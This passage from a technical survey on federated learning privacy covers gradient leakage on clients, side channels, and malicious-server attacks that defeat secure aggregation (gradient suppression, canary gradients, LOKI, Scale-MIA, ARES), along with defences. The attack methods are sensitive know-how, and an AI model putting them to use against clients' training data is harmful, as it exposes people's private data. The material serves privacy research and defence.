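If all four are true, protection in transit and at the server doesn't change type 1 or type 2 leakage. Wei, Liu and colleagues noted in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) that a secure connection doesn't stop an attack on a compromised client before it uploads anything. The survey *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) makes the same point.

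Masking and encryption act on a finished update. In the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the client adds masks to a vector $x_u$, so $x_u$ has to exist first. An encryption scheme likewise needs a message to encrypt. The one exception so far is an option in Confidential Federated Computations, where the client uploads encrypted data and a server enclave computes the gradients. The client then never holds a gradient, but it still holds the data.

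In current practice, local training uses unencrypted data, even in systems that use homomorphic encryption for updates. The general reason, according to Wei and Liu (2024) in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, is that most applications need unencrypted data to compute.

According to the same survey, compromised applications, firmware, operating systems and hypervisors might read that data in memory. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) adds that a phone's operating system has millions of lines of code, which gives attackers many places to look for a flaw. There is little doubt that such attackers exist, but critics can reasonably question whether they could ever read gradients without also being able to read data.

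How well an attacker can reconstruct training data from gradients depends on the conditions, as gradient inversion results from 2019 to 2026 showed. Large batches, many local steps and late rounds of training all make reconstruction harder. Per-example gradients are the easiest to invert, because the attacker doesn't have to separate one example from another.

Wei and Liu summarise which techniques stop which leak. The table uses the numbering from the 2021 paper.

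| Technique and where it is used | Stops type 0 (server) | Stops type 1 (finished update on client) | Stops type 2 (per-example gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | Yes | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption, for aggregation only | Yes | No | No |
| Enclave, for aggregation only | Yes | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption, for local training and aggregation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
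| Enclave, for local training and aggregation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise added at the server | Yes | No | No |
| Noise added by the client after local training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise added to each per-example gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of these entries overstate the protection. Noise added at the server doesn't protect an update if the attacker reads it first, and noise added by the client after local training has the same weakness against type 1.

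The 2021 paper makes the opposite mistake, saying that cryptographic approaches don't secure client data after the server decrypts it for aggregation. This is true of ordinary encryption but not of secure aggregation. The 2024 survey corrects the mistake, saying that secure multiparty computation provides strong protection at the server.

The table also shows that the argument is about where people use these techniques. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* that homomorphic encryption and enclaves could also prevent leakage on the client if every client used them for local training, though this would place a considerable burden on small devices. They don't say the same of secure multiparty computation.

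Secure enclaves and homomorphic encryption both leave training data unprotected before it enters the enclave or is encrypted. The 2024 chapter acknowledges this limit for enclaves. Wei and Liu suggest keeping the data encrypted in storage and letting only the enclave decrypt it. A system using homomorphic encryption would also have to keep the decryption key out of an intruder's reach, which is difficult if the data starts out in readable form on the same phone.

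### The 2021 leakage experiment

Wei and colleagues tested all three types of leakage on the 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digits and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of face photographs. They cropped the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and used only the 62 people with more than 20 pictures each. The model was a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

Each MNIST client held 500 images of two digits and trained in batches of five. Each LFW client held 300 images of about 15 people and trained in batches of three. Both trained locally for 100 iterations, but the attack used gradients from only the first iteration, because early gradients reveal the most. For type 2, the attacker had the gradient of one image. Wei and colleagues tested types 0 and 1 together, using the gradient of one batch.

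The table compares training without a defence to three ways of adding noise. The first adds noise to each client's finished update. The second adds it to every per-example gradient during local training, and the third does the same but reduces the noise over time. The table gives the average reconstruction error for 100 clients and the number of iterations the attack needed. An attack counted as a failure if it had not succeeded after 300 iterations.

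| Images and type of leakage | No defence | Noise after local training | Noise on each example | Decreasing noise on each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, types 0 and 1 | 0.1549 (6 iterations) | 0.6991 (failed) | 0.7695 (failed) | 0.937 (failed) |
| MNIST, type 2 | 0.0008 (7 iterations) | 0.0008 (7 iterations) | 0.739 (failed) | 0.943 (failed) |
| LFW, types 0 and 1 | 0.2214 (24 iterations) | 0.7352 (failed) | 0.8036 (failed) | 0.941 (failed) |
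| LFW, type 2 | 0.0014 (25 iterations) | 0.0014 (25 iterations) | 0.6626 (failed) | 0.945 (failed) |

The error measures how far the reconstruction's pixels are from the original's, so zero would be a perfect copy. (Wei and colleagues call it a root mean square deviation, but their formula contains no root.) Without a defence, the type 2 error is more than 150 times smaller than the error for types 0 and 1.

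Noise added after local training stopped the type 0 and type 1 attacks but did not affect type 2, whose errors (0.0008 and 0.0014) and number of iterations stayed the same. The type 2 attacker sees the gradient from the first local iteration, which the client computes before adding any noise. The experiment confirms that type 2 attacks work under these conditions, but the later noise could not have changed the result of any other attack on that gradient either.

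Wei and colleagues did not test secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or server enclaves, but the same reasoning applies to them. A client can mask or encrypt an update only after computing it, so replacing the late noise with any of these techniques would also leave the type 2 errors at 0.0008 and 0.0014.

They also looked at a scheme in which clients share only some of the gradient's entries, and it failed against all three types. On MNIST, attacks could still succeed when clients pruned up to 30% of the entries, smallest first. A later paper, *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reports that pruning begins to protect MNIST images only when clients remove more than 40% of entries. The threshold is 50% for CIFAR-10 images and 80% for LFW faces. Clients normally prune after local training, so pruning does not hinder an attacker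 who reads per-example gradients.

The figures for types 0 and 1 are weak evidence about ordinary federated averaging, because the attacker had the gradient of three or five images, whereas a real update would combine 100 steps. *SoK* (2024), a review of gradient leakage, reports that studies often take the shortcut of assuming that a client puts all its data into one batch and takes one step. The 2024 chapter by Wei and colleagues reports that reconstruction gets harder with more local iterations, and concludes that sharing updates only after several iterations reduces the risk. The contrary finding by Geiping and colleagues concerned a single image, and a client with hundreds of images is a harder target.

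Batch size and the number of local steps matter much less for type 2, since the attacker reads each gradient before the client averages it. The attack still weakens as training progresses, because gradients shrink towards zero for examples the model already handles well. The images and network tested were also small by current standards.

The 2023 paper tests type 2 leakage more broadly, using three attacks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. Wei and Liu, who published the same success rates, report that the test used 100 examples from each collection.

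| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2019) | 68.6% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Geiping and colleagues (2020) | 100% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Wei and colleagues (2020) | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |

The errors in this later test are larger than in 2021, at 0.120 for MNIST and 0.067 for LFW with the group's own attack, so the exact value of 0.0008 is weak evidence. The success rates are better evidence that a per-example gradient from early training usually reveals a small image.

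### Why not read the data directly?

An attacker who can read a client's gradients would probably be able to read its training data too, and so would have no need for gradient inversion. Wei and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In 2020 they assumed that the attacker compromises the client "in a limited manner", with access to the update and the saved model but not to the private data. The 2023 paper assumes, more specifically, that the client encrypts data in storage and in transit, and that the attacker can't reach the training data before the client decrypts it and feeds it to the model.

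This leaves the data exposed after decryption, when the example and its gradient are in memory together. Wei and Liu themselves warn that data in use sits unencrypted in memory, where malicious software can copy it. Ait Messaoud and colleagues write that malware that scans a device's memory can expose the gradients and lead to "full disclosure of client data", in which case the attacker learns nothing more from the gradients.

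The way gradients are computed strengthens the objection. As with the single neuron, the first layer's weight gradient depends on that layer's input, which is the training example itself. The software therefore has to keep the example in memory until it has computed this gradient, which is the last step for that example. Anyone who copies the whole working memory at that moment gets the example without reconstructing it.

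The assumption is least plausible when the attacker controls the phone's operating system or wrote the training program. An attacker who controls the operating system can read the files when the phone decrypts them, or record what the user types. The training program has to read the examples to train on them. The client's owner, whom the threat model allows to read local training results, already has the data.

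There are more plausible cases, in which the intruder sees only part of what is on the device:

- The intruder arrives after training. A client that has lost its connection may still store a finished update or a saved model, although it has encrypted the data again or deleted it.
- The intruder can read only some of the memory, for instance through a flaw that exposes what another program left behind in a graphics processor.
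- The organisation gives people different permissions. A hospital might restrict access to patient records but let a contractor see the logs and saved models of a training run.
- The client trains inside an enclave that protects the data but leaves some gradients outside.

The first and third cases mostly concern type 1, since saved files usually contain finished updates or whole models. A type 2 leak requires an attacker who can read memory during training but sees too little of it to find the example itself. Few attackers seem to fit that description, so type 2 is the hardest leak to imagine occurring on its own, even though it allows the most accurate reconstructions.

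The last case can also fail, as it does in the system of Ait Messaoud and colleagues, which runs selected layers of the network in TrustZone, the enclave technology in many phone processors. They found that protecting only the second layer was enough to prevent gradient inversion. But by their description, the first layer then runs in ordinary memory, and its input is the training image. Their attacker has full administrator rights and could presumably read the image there. The system can keep training data in secure storage, but mainly between rounds.

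Where the assumption holds, a gradient leak defeats measures that would otherwise work. Encrypting stored records doesn't protect them if an attacker can reconstruct some of them from an unencrypted update, and deleting the records doesn't help if a copy of the update remains. An organisation that uses federated learning should therefore restrict access to updates, saved models and training logs as strictly as access to the data.

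The attacker also needs the model. Wei and colleagues explain in a 2024 chapter that reconstruction requires computing gradients on the same model and is difficult for someone who can't. This is a small obstacle on a compromised client, which has just downloaded the model.

According to the same chapter, a leak during local training reveals only the data of the client where the attacker is, unless clients send their gradients directly to one another. A compromised server without secure aggregation exposes every participant. Masks and encryption therefore prevent the leak that affects the most people, but not the other two. If clients share a homomorphic encryption key, however, a leak on one client can also expose the others, because an intruder could steal the key and use it to decrypt their ciphertexts.

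If an intruder on the client can read the data directly, gradient inversion matters less there as a separate threat. But the client is then even more exposed than if the intruder could see only its gradients, and masking the update still doesn't help. Secure aggregation therefore doesn't protect the whole process.

### Evidence from real devices

There is no known published case of someone reading gradients from a working federated client and using them to reconstruct its training data. Someone may have done so without publishing it, but the evidence for type 1 and type 2 leakage comes from laboratory programs that supplied the attack with gradients.

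Wei and colleagues ran their 2021 experiments on a single computer that simulated all the clients. Ait Messaoud and colleagues used a small physical computer, a Raspberry Pi, but only to measure how much time and memory their protection takes. They ran the attacks separately with existing Python code and imitated the enclave by deleting the gradients it would have hidden. Reconstruction worked on a small network, but they couldn't get a clear image from a larger one, AlexNet, even without protection.

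A client can also be observed through side channels, which are physical or technical traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or memory accesses. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) describe side channels in federated learning as largely unexplored. They trained models on three real clients (an Nvidia Jetson board, a Windows laptop and a MacBook) and recorded the encrypted Wi-Fi traffic between them and the server.

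Shuvo and colleagues could tell what kind of model each client was training from the sizes and timing of its packets. Their attack distinguished convolutional networks, which usually process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings. Its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was over 98% when all the models were of known kinds and up to 91% when unknown kinds could appear. They assumed that clients did not change their network addresses to avoid tracking. The attack revealed no gradients or training data. Only an outsider would learn anything from it, because the server and the clients already know the kind of model.

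*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) comes closer to observing the training computation. Its attack ran on a machine with several graphics processors and monitored the cache of one of them while a network trained on MNIST. Cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory, rose with the size of the network's hidden layer, enough to tell four sizes apart. The paper calls the result preliminary, and a layer's size reveals far less than a training example would.

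Other work has recovered more from memory, though not during federated training. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that on some Apple, Qualcomm and AMD graphics processors, one program could read data that another had left in a fast part of the memory. They used this to follow another user's conversation with a language model. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, the researchers believe the flaw may affect many machine-learning programs, because neural networks use this memory heavily. The flaw did not appear in tests on NVIDIA processors.

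This attack is the best real example of the partial access that Wei and colleagues assume, since the attacker sees fragments of another program's computation but cannot open its files. Training uses the same kinds of operations as running a model, so it might leave similar fragments. But Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the attack on a chatbot's output, and it is unclear whether fragments from training would include usable gradients, or the training examples as well.

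A complete copy of a device's memory can reveal a whole model. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for investigators who need to examine a model that has continued to learn on a device. The tool recovered 30 models from main memory and graphics memory with 100% accuracy. It did not recover gradients or training examples, but the result makes it hard to argue that a network's numbers are too scattered in memory to find.

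Most research on side channels in neural-network hardware focuses on leaks of a model's design and weights. The examples in the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) are mainly of this kind, although some attacks also recover parts of the model's input or predict its output.

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, measured the power use of two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in sensors and appliances, while the devices ran a trained model. From the measurements, they inferred whether a given image had been in the training set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored up to 0.907. In 11 of 16 configurations, it did better than an attack that uses the model's predicted label.

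The attacker needs physical access to the device, an identical device to practise on, knowledge of the model's design and similar data. The attacker must also already have the image, since the attack only tests whether it was in the training set. The measurements come from a finished model, so they don't show whether anything leaks during local training.

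## Attacks in which the server shapes the update before it is encrypted

A malicious server can shape a client's update without compromising the client, because the client computes the update from a model that the server chose. By manipulating that model, the server can make the update reveal more about the client's data, or make the other clients' updates contribute nothing to the sum. The cryptography still works as intended, because the manipulation happens before the client masks or encrypts its update.

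### Why the encryption doesn't help

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, show how a malicious server can exploit the assumption, in the security proofs for secure aggregation, that it can't influence an honest client's input. The vector that client $u$ masks depends on its data $D_u$ and on the weights $w_u$ it has just received:

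$$x_u = U(w_u, D_u)$$

Here $U$ stands for local training. The server can't read $D_u$, but it can choose the weights $w_u$ freely, including different ones for each client. Secure aggregation doesn't restrict what the server makes the clients compute.

Pasquini and colleagues replace the secure aggregation protocol with the imaginary trusted party from its security definition, and their attacks work just as well. The server needs no colluding clients, and a trustworthy directory of client keys doesn't prevent the attacks. The researchers compare the flaw to missing input validation in ordinary software, since the client runs a computation on whatever an untrusted server sends.

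The same reasoning applies to any technique that gives the server the sum. An enclave that only adds up updates releases the same total as masking does. Homomorphic encryption can protect clients better if only they can decrypt, because the server then gains nothing from manipulating the model until someone gives it the decrypted result, which a single colluding client could do.

### Different models for different clients

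In a model inconsistency attack, the server sends different clients different versions of the model in the same round. The simplest form of the attack, which Pasquini and colleagues call gradient suppression, leaves only the target's update in the sum.

One attack exploits the way ReLU zeroes negative values. If every neuron in a layer receives a negative value whatever the input, the layer's output is constant and its gradient is zero. This sometimes happens by accident during training, but a malicious server can cause it on purpose to make a client's whole gradient zero regardless of its data. The server sends such a model to every client except the target, which gets a normal one.

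Suppose clients A, B and C would normally send 5, 8 and 4. If B and C receive the manipulated model, they each send 0, and the sum is A's update, 5. Masks still hide each message, and three clients took part, so the round meets any minimum group size up to three. The sum would still be 5 with a million clients if all of them except A received the manipulated model. The attack also works with FedAvg, because a model with a zero gradient doesn't change however many local steps the client takes.

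Gradient suppression lets the server target only one client per round, and the server must then reconstruct the data from that client's update. Large batches and many local steps make this as hard as it would be in federated learning without secure aggregation.

Their second attack, the canary gradient, reveals one fact about the target's data, such as whether a particular photograph is in the current batch. The server prepares the target's model so that a few chosen entries of the gradient are non-zero only if the photograph is present. It sends the other clients models for which those entries are always zero, so their sum comes from the target alone. The rest of each model trains almost normally.

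Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on ResNet-20, an image network, using two of its weights, about 0.0007% of the total. The server needs the photograph and a collection of images of the same general kind as the client's, though not from the same source. Across three image collections, the attack detected every photograph that was present. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst configuration.

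These figures come from testing each batch once without the photograph and once with it. An accuracy of 99% with no misses therefore means a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without the photograph. If the server tests 1,000 clients and one has the photograph, it will get about 20 false alarms and one correct detection. But the images that cause false alarms tend to resemble the target, so the server learns something about the client's data even from a false alarm.

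Another attack, from *Fishing for User Data* (Wen et al., 2022), isolates one image without silencing the other clients by manipulating the model so that the image's gradient dominates the total. According to *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma et al., 2023), this attack takes several rounds to prepare, recovers one image at a time and doesn't always succeed.

### Checking that all clients hold the same model

Clients that the server isn't targeting can easily detect gradient suppression, because their gradients are zero everywhere, which almost never happens in normal training. If they refuse to continue, too few clients remain to complete the protocol and the server gets no sum. The targeted client can't detect the attack alone, because the model it receives is normal.

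This check doesn't catch the canary gradient, since honest gradients also contain many zeros. It can also miss a weaker form of suppression, in which the server sends an untrained model to the target and a well-trained one to the other clients. The untrained model produces a much larger gradient, so the sum is a noisy copy of the target's update.

A more general solution, which *ACORN* also suggests, is for clients to compare hashes of the model. Each client signs its hash and sends it to the others through the server, and a client that finds a mismatch stops. The signatures prevent the server from replacing a hash. This takes another exchange of messages, which clients can combine with the setup of secure aggregation if they are running it anyway. They must also know one another's public keys in advance, as the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues already requires.

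Pasquini and colleagues also propose a way to build the check into the masks. To make the mask it shares with client $v$, client $u$ combines their shared seed $s_{u,v}$ with the weights it received:

$$F(s_{u,v}, w_u)$$

where $F$ is a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. If both clients hold the same weights, they compute the same mask and it cancels. Otherwise the two masks differ and the sum is useless. In the earlier example, A and B shared the mask 37. If B had received a different model, its mask might have come out as 58, and the total would be wrong by 37 − 58 = −21. The server couldn't correct this, because it knows neither number. No additional messages are necessary.

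Either check would stop both gradient suppression and the canary gradient if all clients are supposed to have the same model. In asynchronous systems such as Papaya, honest clients may hold different versions. Pasquini and colleagues say that finding an efficient solution for such systems is an open problem.

Neither check stops a server that sends the same manipulated model to everyone.

### Models that retain their inputs

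A malicious server can send clients a model that copies their training examples into the gradient. The server can recover an input by dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, but only if a single example activates that neuron. Such neurons arise by chance in an ordinary model, but the server can design the model to have many of them.

In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl and colleagues have the server add two fully connected layers to the front of the model. Every neuron in the first layer measures the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, but has a different threshold. Suppose one neuron responds to images A, B and C, and the neuron with the next higher threshold responds only to B and C. The difference between their gradients comes from A alone, so dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers A. If two images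 fall between the same two thresholds, the result is a mixture of both.

The server must be allowed to change the architecture and needs a good estimate of how brightness varies in the clients' data. It can then recover many images at once with very little computation. *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reimplemented the attack, which recovered 83% of a batch of 256 small photographs in about a third of a second.

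Under secure aggregation, the images of all the clients share the same neurons, so the added layer has to grow with the total number of images. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 100 clients with 64 small images each would require about 157 million additional weights. Enlarging the layer in this way can preserve the attack's success rate with FedSGD, but the basic version fails with FedAvg because the weights change during local training.

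Fowl and colleagues proposed a variant for FedAvg with a different activation function, but it works with only a few clients. Adding neurons puts their thresholds closer together and requires larger weights. Computers usually store weights to about seven significant digits, so rounding erases a small change to a large weight, such as adding 0.01 to 1,000,000. Zhao and colleagues found that the variant recovered 7.6% of the images with 15 clients and less than 1% with 30.

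In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch and colleagues change only the weights, choosing them at random but with a bias towards negative values so that each neuron responds to few examples. This separates images less reliably than ordered thresholds do. In *ARES* (2026), Gong, Zhang and colleagues found that the threshold method recovered about seven times as many images from batches of 64 and 256. The share of images recovered with the biased weights also falls as more clients join, even if the layer grows in proportion, and Zhao and colleagues list the attack as unsuitable for FedAvg. To get round secure aggregation, Boenisch and colleagues add fake devices that contribute nothing to the sum.

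### LOKI and the cost of a larger model

LOKI, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, combines retained inputs with model inconsistency. The server adds a convolutional layer in front of two fully connected layers and sends each client a version that passes its images through different channels. The clients' gradients therefore end up at different positions in the sum and don't mix, so the server can tell which client each image came from.

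The main test of LOKI used FedAvg with 100 clients, each of which had 64 images and took 40 local steps. From the sum of the clients' updates in one round, LOKI recovered 5,290 of 6,400 images from CIFAR-100 (83%), 81% from Tiny ImageNet and 77% from MNIST. The previous best combination of methods recovered less than 1%, because it could recover images from only one client. LOKI's success rate stayed high in further tests with up to 500 clients. It did better with FedAvg than with FedSGD, because once an image had activated a neuron, the resulting change in the weights usually stopped later images from activating it.

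LOKI also needs less prior knowledge, because the server can start with a rough guess about the brightness of the images and refine it by observing which neurons gave clean results. On a collection of medical scans, where each client held only one type of image, a single round of this refinement increased the number of recovered images by up to 62%.

If the added layer stays the same size, the attack recovers more images from a client with more data, but a smaller share of that data. The size of the model is a more serious limit. For 100 clients with 64 images each, LOKI adds about 80 million weights, half as many as *Robbing the Fed* would need. Zhao and colleagues note that 98% of these weights are zero, so the model could be compressed. But masking replaces every entry of the update with a random number, so the update can't be compressed. At 32 bits per entry, each client would have to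 upload more than 300 megabytes to train on images of 32 by 32 pixels, which the phone's owner or software on the phone could detect.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that sends every client the same model. It recovers slightly fewer images and no longer reveals which client each one came from, and its added layers are as large as those in *Robbing the Fed*. But it would pass any check that all clients hold the same model, so such checks can't be the only defence.

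### Attacks that leave the architecture unchanged

Clients could reject any model whose architecture differs from the agreed one. Shi et al. and Gong et al. both argue that this makes added layers too conspicuous, and their attacks change only the weights.

Scale-MIA uses the fully connected layers that many image classifiers already have near the end. The earlier layers reduce each image to a short list of numbers. The server sets the weights so that it can recover these lists from the gradient, then turns them back into images with a second network it has trained beforehand. To train that network, the server needs some images similar to the clients' own. In one test, 500 images, or 1% of the training data, were enough.

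The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that Scale-MIA recovered from the sum of eight clients' updates. The totals count all the clients' images together. Shi and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of similarity to the original, was above 18 decibels, which they consider enough to recognise the content.

| Images in the round | FedSGD | FedAvg with 5 local steps |
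|---|---|---|
| 64 | 93% | 91% |
| 128 | 90% | 84% |
| 256 | 85% | 80% |
| 512 | 71% | 64% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 45% |

Varying the number of clients from 5 to 30 made little difference as long as the total number of images stayed at 300. The attack's success depends instead on the ratio of images to neurons in the first fully connected layer, which had 1,024 neurons in this network. It works well while there are fewer than half as many images as neurons. A real round of 1,000 phones with 64 examples each would contain 64,000 images, so the attack would probably recover only a small fraction. Five local steps are also few compared with the hundreds a client may take in FedAvg.

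Scale-MIA requires two consecutive fully connected layers, and some common networks have only one. How much it recovers also depends on the server's example images. When these showed monarch butterflies, the attack recovered 79% of a batch of 256 images of another butterfly species but only 47% of a batch of frogs. The server can't tell which client a recovered image came from.

ARES, an attack by Gong and colleagues, needs no example images because it relies on photographs, sound and text being compressible. A photograph can be described well by far fewer numbers than it has pixels. ARES recovers what entered a fully connected layer and then searches for the simplest image that would have produced it. The server only has to assume that the clients scale their data in a standard way.

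Calculations suggest that ARES can separate more than 80% of a batch of 384 examples when the network has two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons. Measured rates differed from calculated rates by 3.5% on average. But all the networks tested had just four layers, and ARES needs linear layers followed by a ReLU or a similar function. The FedAvg test used batches of only eight images.

Gong and colleagues tested their attack under secure aggregation with 10 clients holding 320 or 640 images in total. They kept the clients' gradients apart by sending each client different weights, as LOKI does, so a check that all clients had received the same model would have stopped the attack in that form. The average PSNR was above 50 decibels, compared with about 7 for LOKI. They explain that LOKI loses information when clients scale their images to centre the values on zero, because the ReLU then discards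 about half of the values. Shi and colleagues got clear images from their own version of LOKI, so LOKI's success may depend heavily on this kind of ordinary preprocessing.

The PSNR figures for ARES may overstate the quality of its reconstructions. The paper equates a theoretical error of 0.25 with 54 decibels, which is right only if pixel values run up to 255. But the theory assumes values with a standard deviation of one, and at that scale the same error would be far more visible.

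The attack by Diana and colleagues in *No More Guessing* also does not change the model architecture. It needs no example data, only the range of possible values for each input. It assumes FedSGD, with each client computing one gradient on all its data.

### Inspecting the model and attesting the server

The table compares the checks clients could make. It separates attacks that send clients different models from attacks that send everyone the same manipulated model.

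| Check | Different models for different clients | One manipulated model for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to send an all-zero update | Stops gradient suppression only | No |
| Comparing signed hashes of the model | Yes | No |
| Masks that depend on the model | Yes | No |
| Rejecting changes to the architecture | Only if the attack adds layers | Only if the attack adds layers |
| Inspecting the weights | Sometimes | Sometimes |
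| Attesting only the program that adds the updates | No | No |
| Attesting the program that also produces and distributes the model | Yes | Yes, if the starting model and training rules are sound |

An architecture check is easy, but it works only if the agreed architecture is harmless. Zhao and colleagues note that many image networks already contain convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, which LOKI could use without adding its own. The recovered images then lose resolution but remain recognisable. A server operator that also designs the model can include suitable layers from the start.

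Inspecting the weights is harder because nobody has a complete description of what a malicious model looks like. A client could look for the rows of identical weights or large groups of zeros that several of the attacks produce. But Zhao and colleagues argue that a server can disguise its changes, and that phones may lack the computing power for a thorough inspection. Shi and colleagues add that the first round is especially hard to check, because a new model can legitimately start with almost any weights.

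Clients could check later rounds more strictly if they could verify where the weights came from. In FedAvg, the previous model and the aggregate determine each new model, so an enclave could calculate the new model and sign it, and clients could refuse to train on anything without that signature. This would require attestation of the whole training program, not only the part that adds the updates. Papaya's enclave, for example, handles only the masks, so its attestation report does not cover the model that the ordinary server sends out.

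Even an attested training program could start from a malicious model, so someone independent would have to inspect the initial model. The noise that an attested program can add in Google's Confidential Federated Computations protects clients whatever model they received.

### Clients that train different parts of a model

Some schemes let phones with less memory or slower processors train only part of the model. Clients then have different models by design, which can weaken secure aggregation even if no one manipulates the weights. Suppose client A trains both halves of a model while B and C train only the first half. The sum for the second half is then A's update alone. A minimum group size does not prevent this, because it applies to the round and not to each entry of the update.

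*Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) presents two attacks on model-heterogeneous schemes that use secure aggregation. The Convergence Rate Attack applies when clients train the same part of the model, and the Rolling Model Attack applies when the parts change from round to round. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a malicious server could reconstruct the data of a target group almost perfectly for batches of up to 20 examples.

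Comparing hashes of the downloaded models doesn't work here, because honest clients hold different parts of the model. Clients could instead compare a hash of the full model and verify that their own part belongs to it. This would stop the server from altering individual parts, but the group training a given part might still be too small. Each part would also need a minimum number of genuine clients, and clients would need a way to verify that this minimum is met.

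### How realistic is a malicious server?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that these attacks are a limited threat in practice. They found that malicious servers that manipulate the model face a trade-off between reconstructing data well and avoiding detection. The trade-off is sharpest in realistic systems, which use FedAvg and normalisation layers (layers that rescale values inside the network). They conclude that clients can often detect an attack through basic monitoring, with little overhead.

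The results above partly support this. *Robbing the Fed* fails with FedAvg and more than a few clients, LOKI makes the model enormous, and Scale-MIA weakens as the number of images grows. The canary gradient may be an exception, because it changes the model very little and works with FedAvg. However, it reveals only one fact about one client, and checking that all clients received the same model stops it.

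Other evidence suggests that clients can't rely on noticing an attack. Shi and colleagues tested Scale-MIA over 50 rounds of training and found that the final model was 73.0% accurate both without an attack and after attacks in the first five rounds, so its accuracy wouldn't have revealed them. Many of these attacks also need only one round, so a client has to detect the manipulation before it sends its update, because detecting it later can't undo the leak.

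A detectable attack can also go unnoticed if nobody checks for it. On phones, the company that runs the server often writes the client software too, so it could leave out the check or turn it off for selected users. A hospital that runs its own client software and employs people who can inspect a model is much better placed to detect an attack. The argument from detection is therefore stronger for small groups of organisations than for phones, although a malicious server would find the most clients on phones.

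In *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, Suliman, Leith and Halimi studied Google's Gboard keyboard by intercepting an Android phone's traffic in 2023. They found that the phone's requests for settings included identifiers for the device and the user's Google account. The server's replies determined which training group the phone joined, so Google could in principle have chosen participants individually. Phones could also run a preliminary program from the server and return the result without aggregation. The study does not show that Google misused these capabilities, and the software may have changed since.

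Someone other than the server's operator could carry out the attack. Gong and colleagues point out that an outsider who briefly breaks into the server could send out a malicious model. Suliman and colleagues consider federated learning as a service, where one company runs the system and many app developers supply the models. Users might have good reason to trust the company but know nothing about the developers. App stores already struggle to police developers, and a model that retains its inputs is harder to recognise than an app that asks for too many permissions.

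Suliman and colleagues think it is probably hopeless to defend users against an actively malicious service, since it can invent clients, manipulate the model and compromise the key directory all at once. They also question what federated learning adds, because users who have to trust the operator anyway could send it their raw data and trust it to keep the data only in memory and delete it after training. In their view, the two arrangements appear equally private.

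Abuse can be easier to detect in federated learning than when the operator holds the raw data. An operator with raw data can copy it without leaving any trace outside its own machines. To abuse federated learning, it has to send a manipulated model to devices it doesn't own, where a researcher with a single phone might find it. If it must send everyone the same model, it can't avoid the phones of people who are likely to look. Checking that every device receives the same model is therefore useful even against attacks the check can't stop directly, provided that outsiders can read the models and the client software makes the comparison.

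## What the aggregate reveals

Suppose the server is honest-but-curious, no client helps it, nobody reads anything on the clients, and the server sees only the sum of each round's updates. Input privacy then holds completely, but output privacy isn't guaranteed, because the sum still depends on the clients' data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) gives a medical example, in which several institutions use secure aggregation to combine summaries of their donors' immune cells. The combined result tends to fit those donors better than it fits other people, so someone who already has a person's measurements can test whether that person was a donor without seeing any institution's summary.

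People who rely on the sum for privacy usually hope for blurring, anonymity or both. Blurring means that adding many updates together makes each one unrecognisable. Anonymity means that even if the server recovers something from the sum, it can't tell whose it was. In the vocabulary example of Bonawitz and colleagues, the sum reveals the words but not who typed them, so it offers only anonymity. Either can fail without the other, because a sum may expose a photograph without revealing whose it is, or show that a particular client sent a particular update without exposing any photograph.

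### How much information a sum carries

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure blurring with mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the simplest case, each of $N$ clients sends a single number drawn from the same bell curve. The sum then carries

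$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}$$

bits about any one client's number. That is half a bit with two clients, 0.037 bits with 20 and 0.0007 bits with 1,000.

Real updates have many entries, and their distribution isn't exactly a bell curve. For one round of FedSGD with batches of size $B$, Elkordy and colleagues prove that the sum carries at most

$$d^*\left[\frac{C}{(N-1)B} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}\right]$$

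about one client's update. Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which is at most the number of weights, and $C$ depends on the gradients' distribution. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$. Over $T$ rounds, the bound is $T$ times as large.

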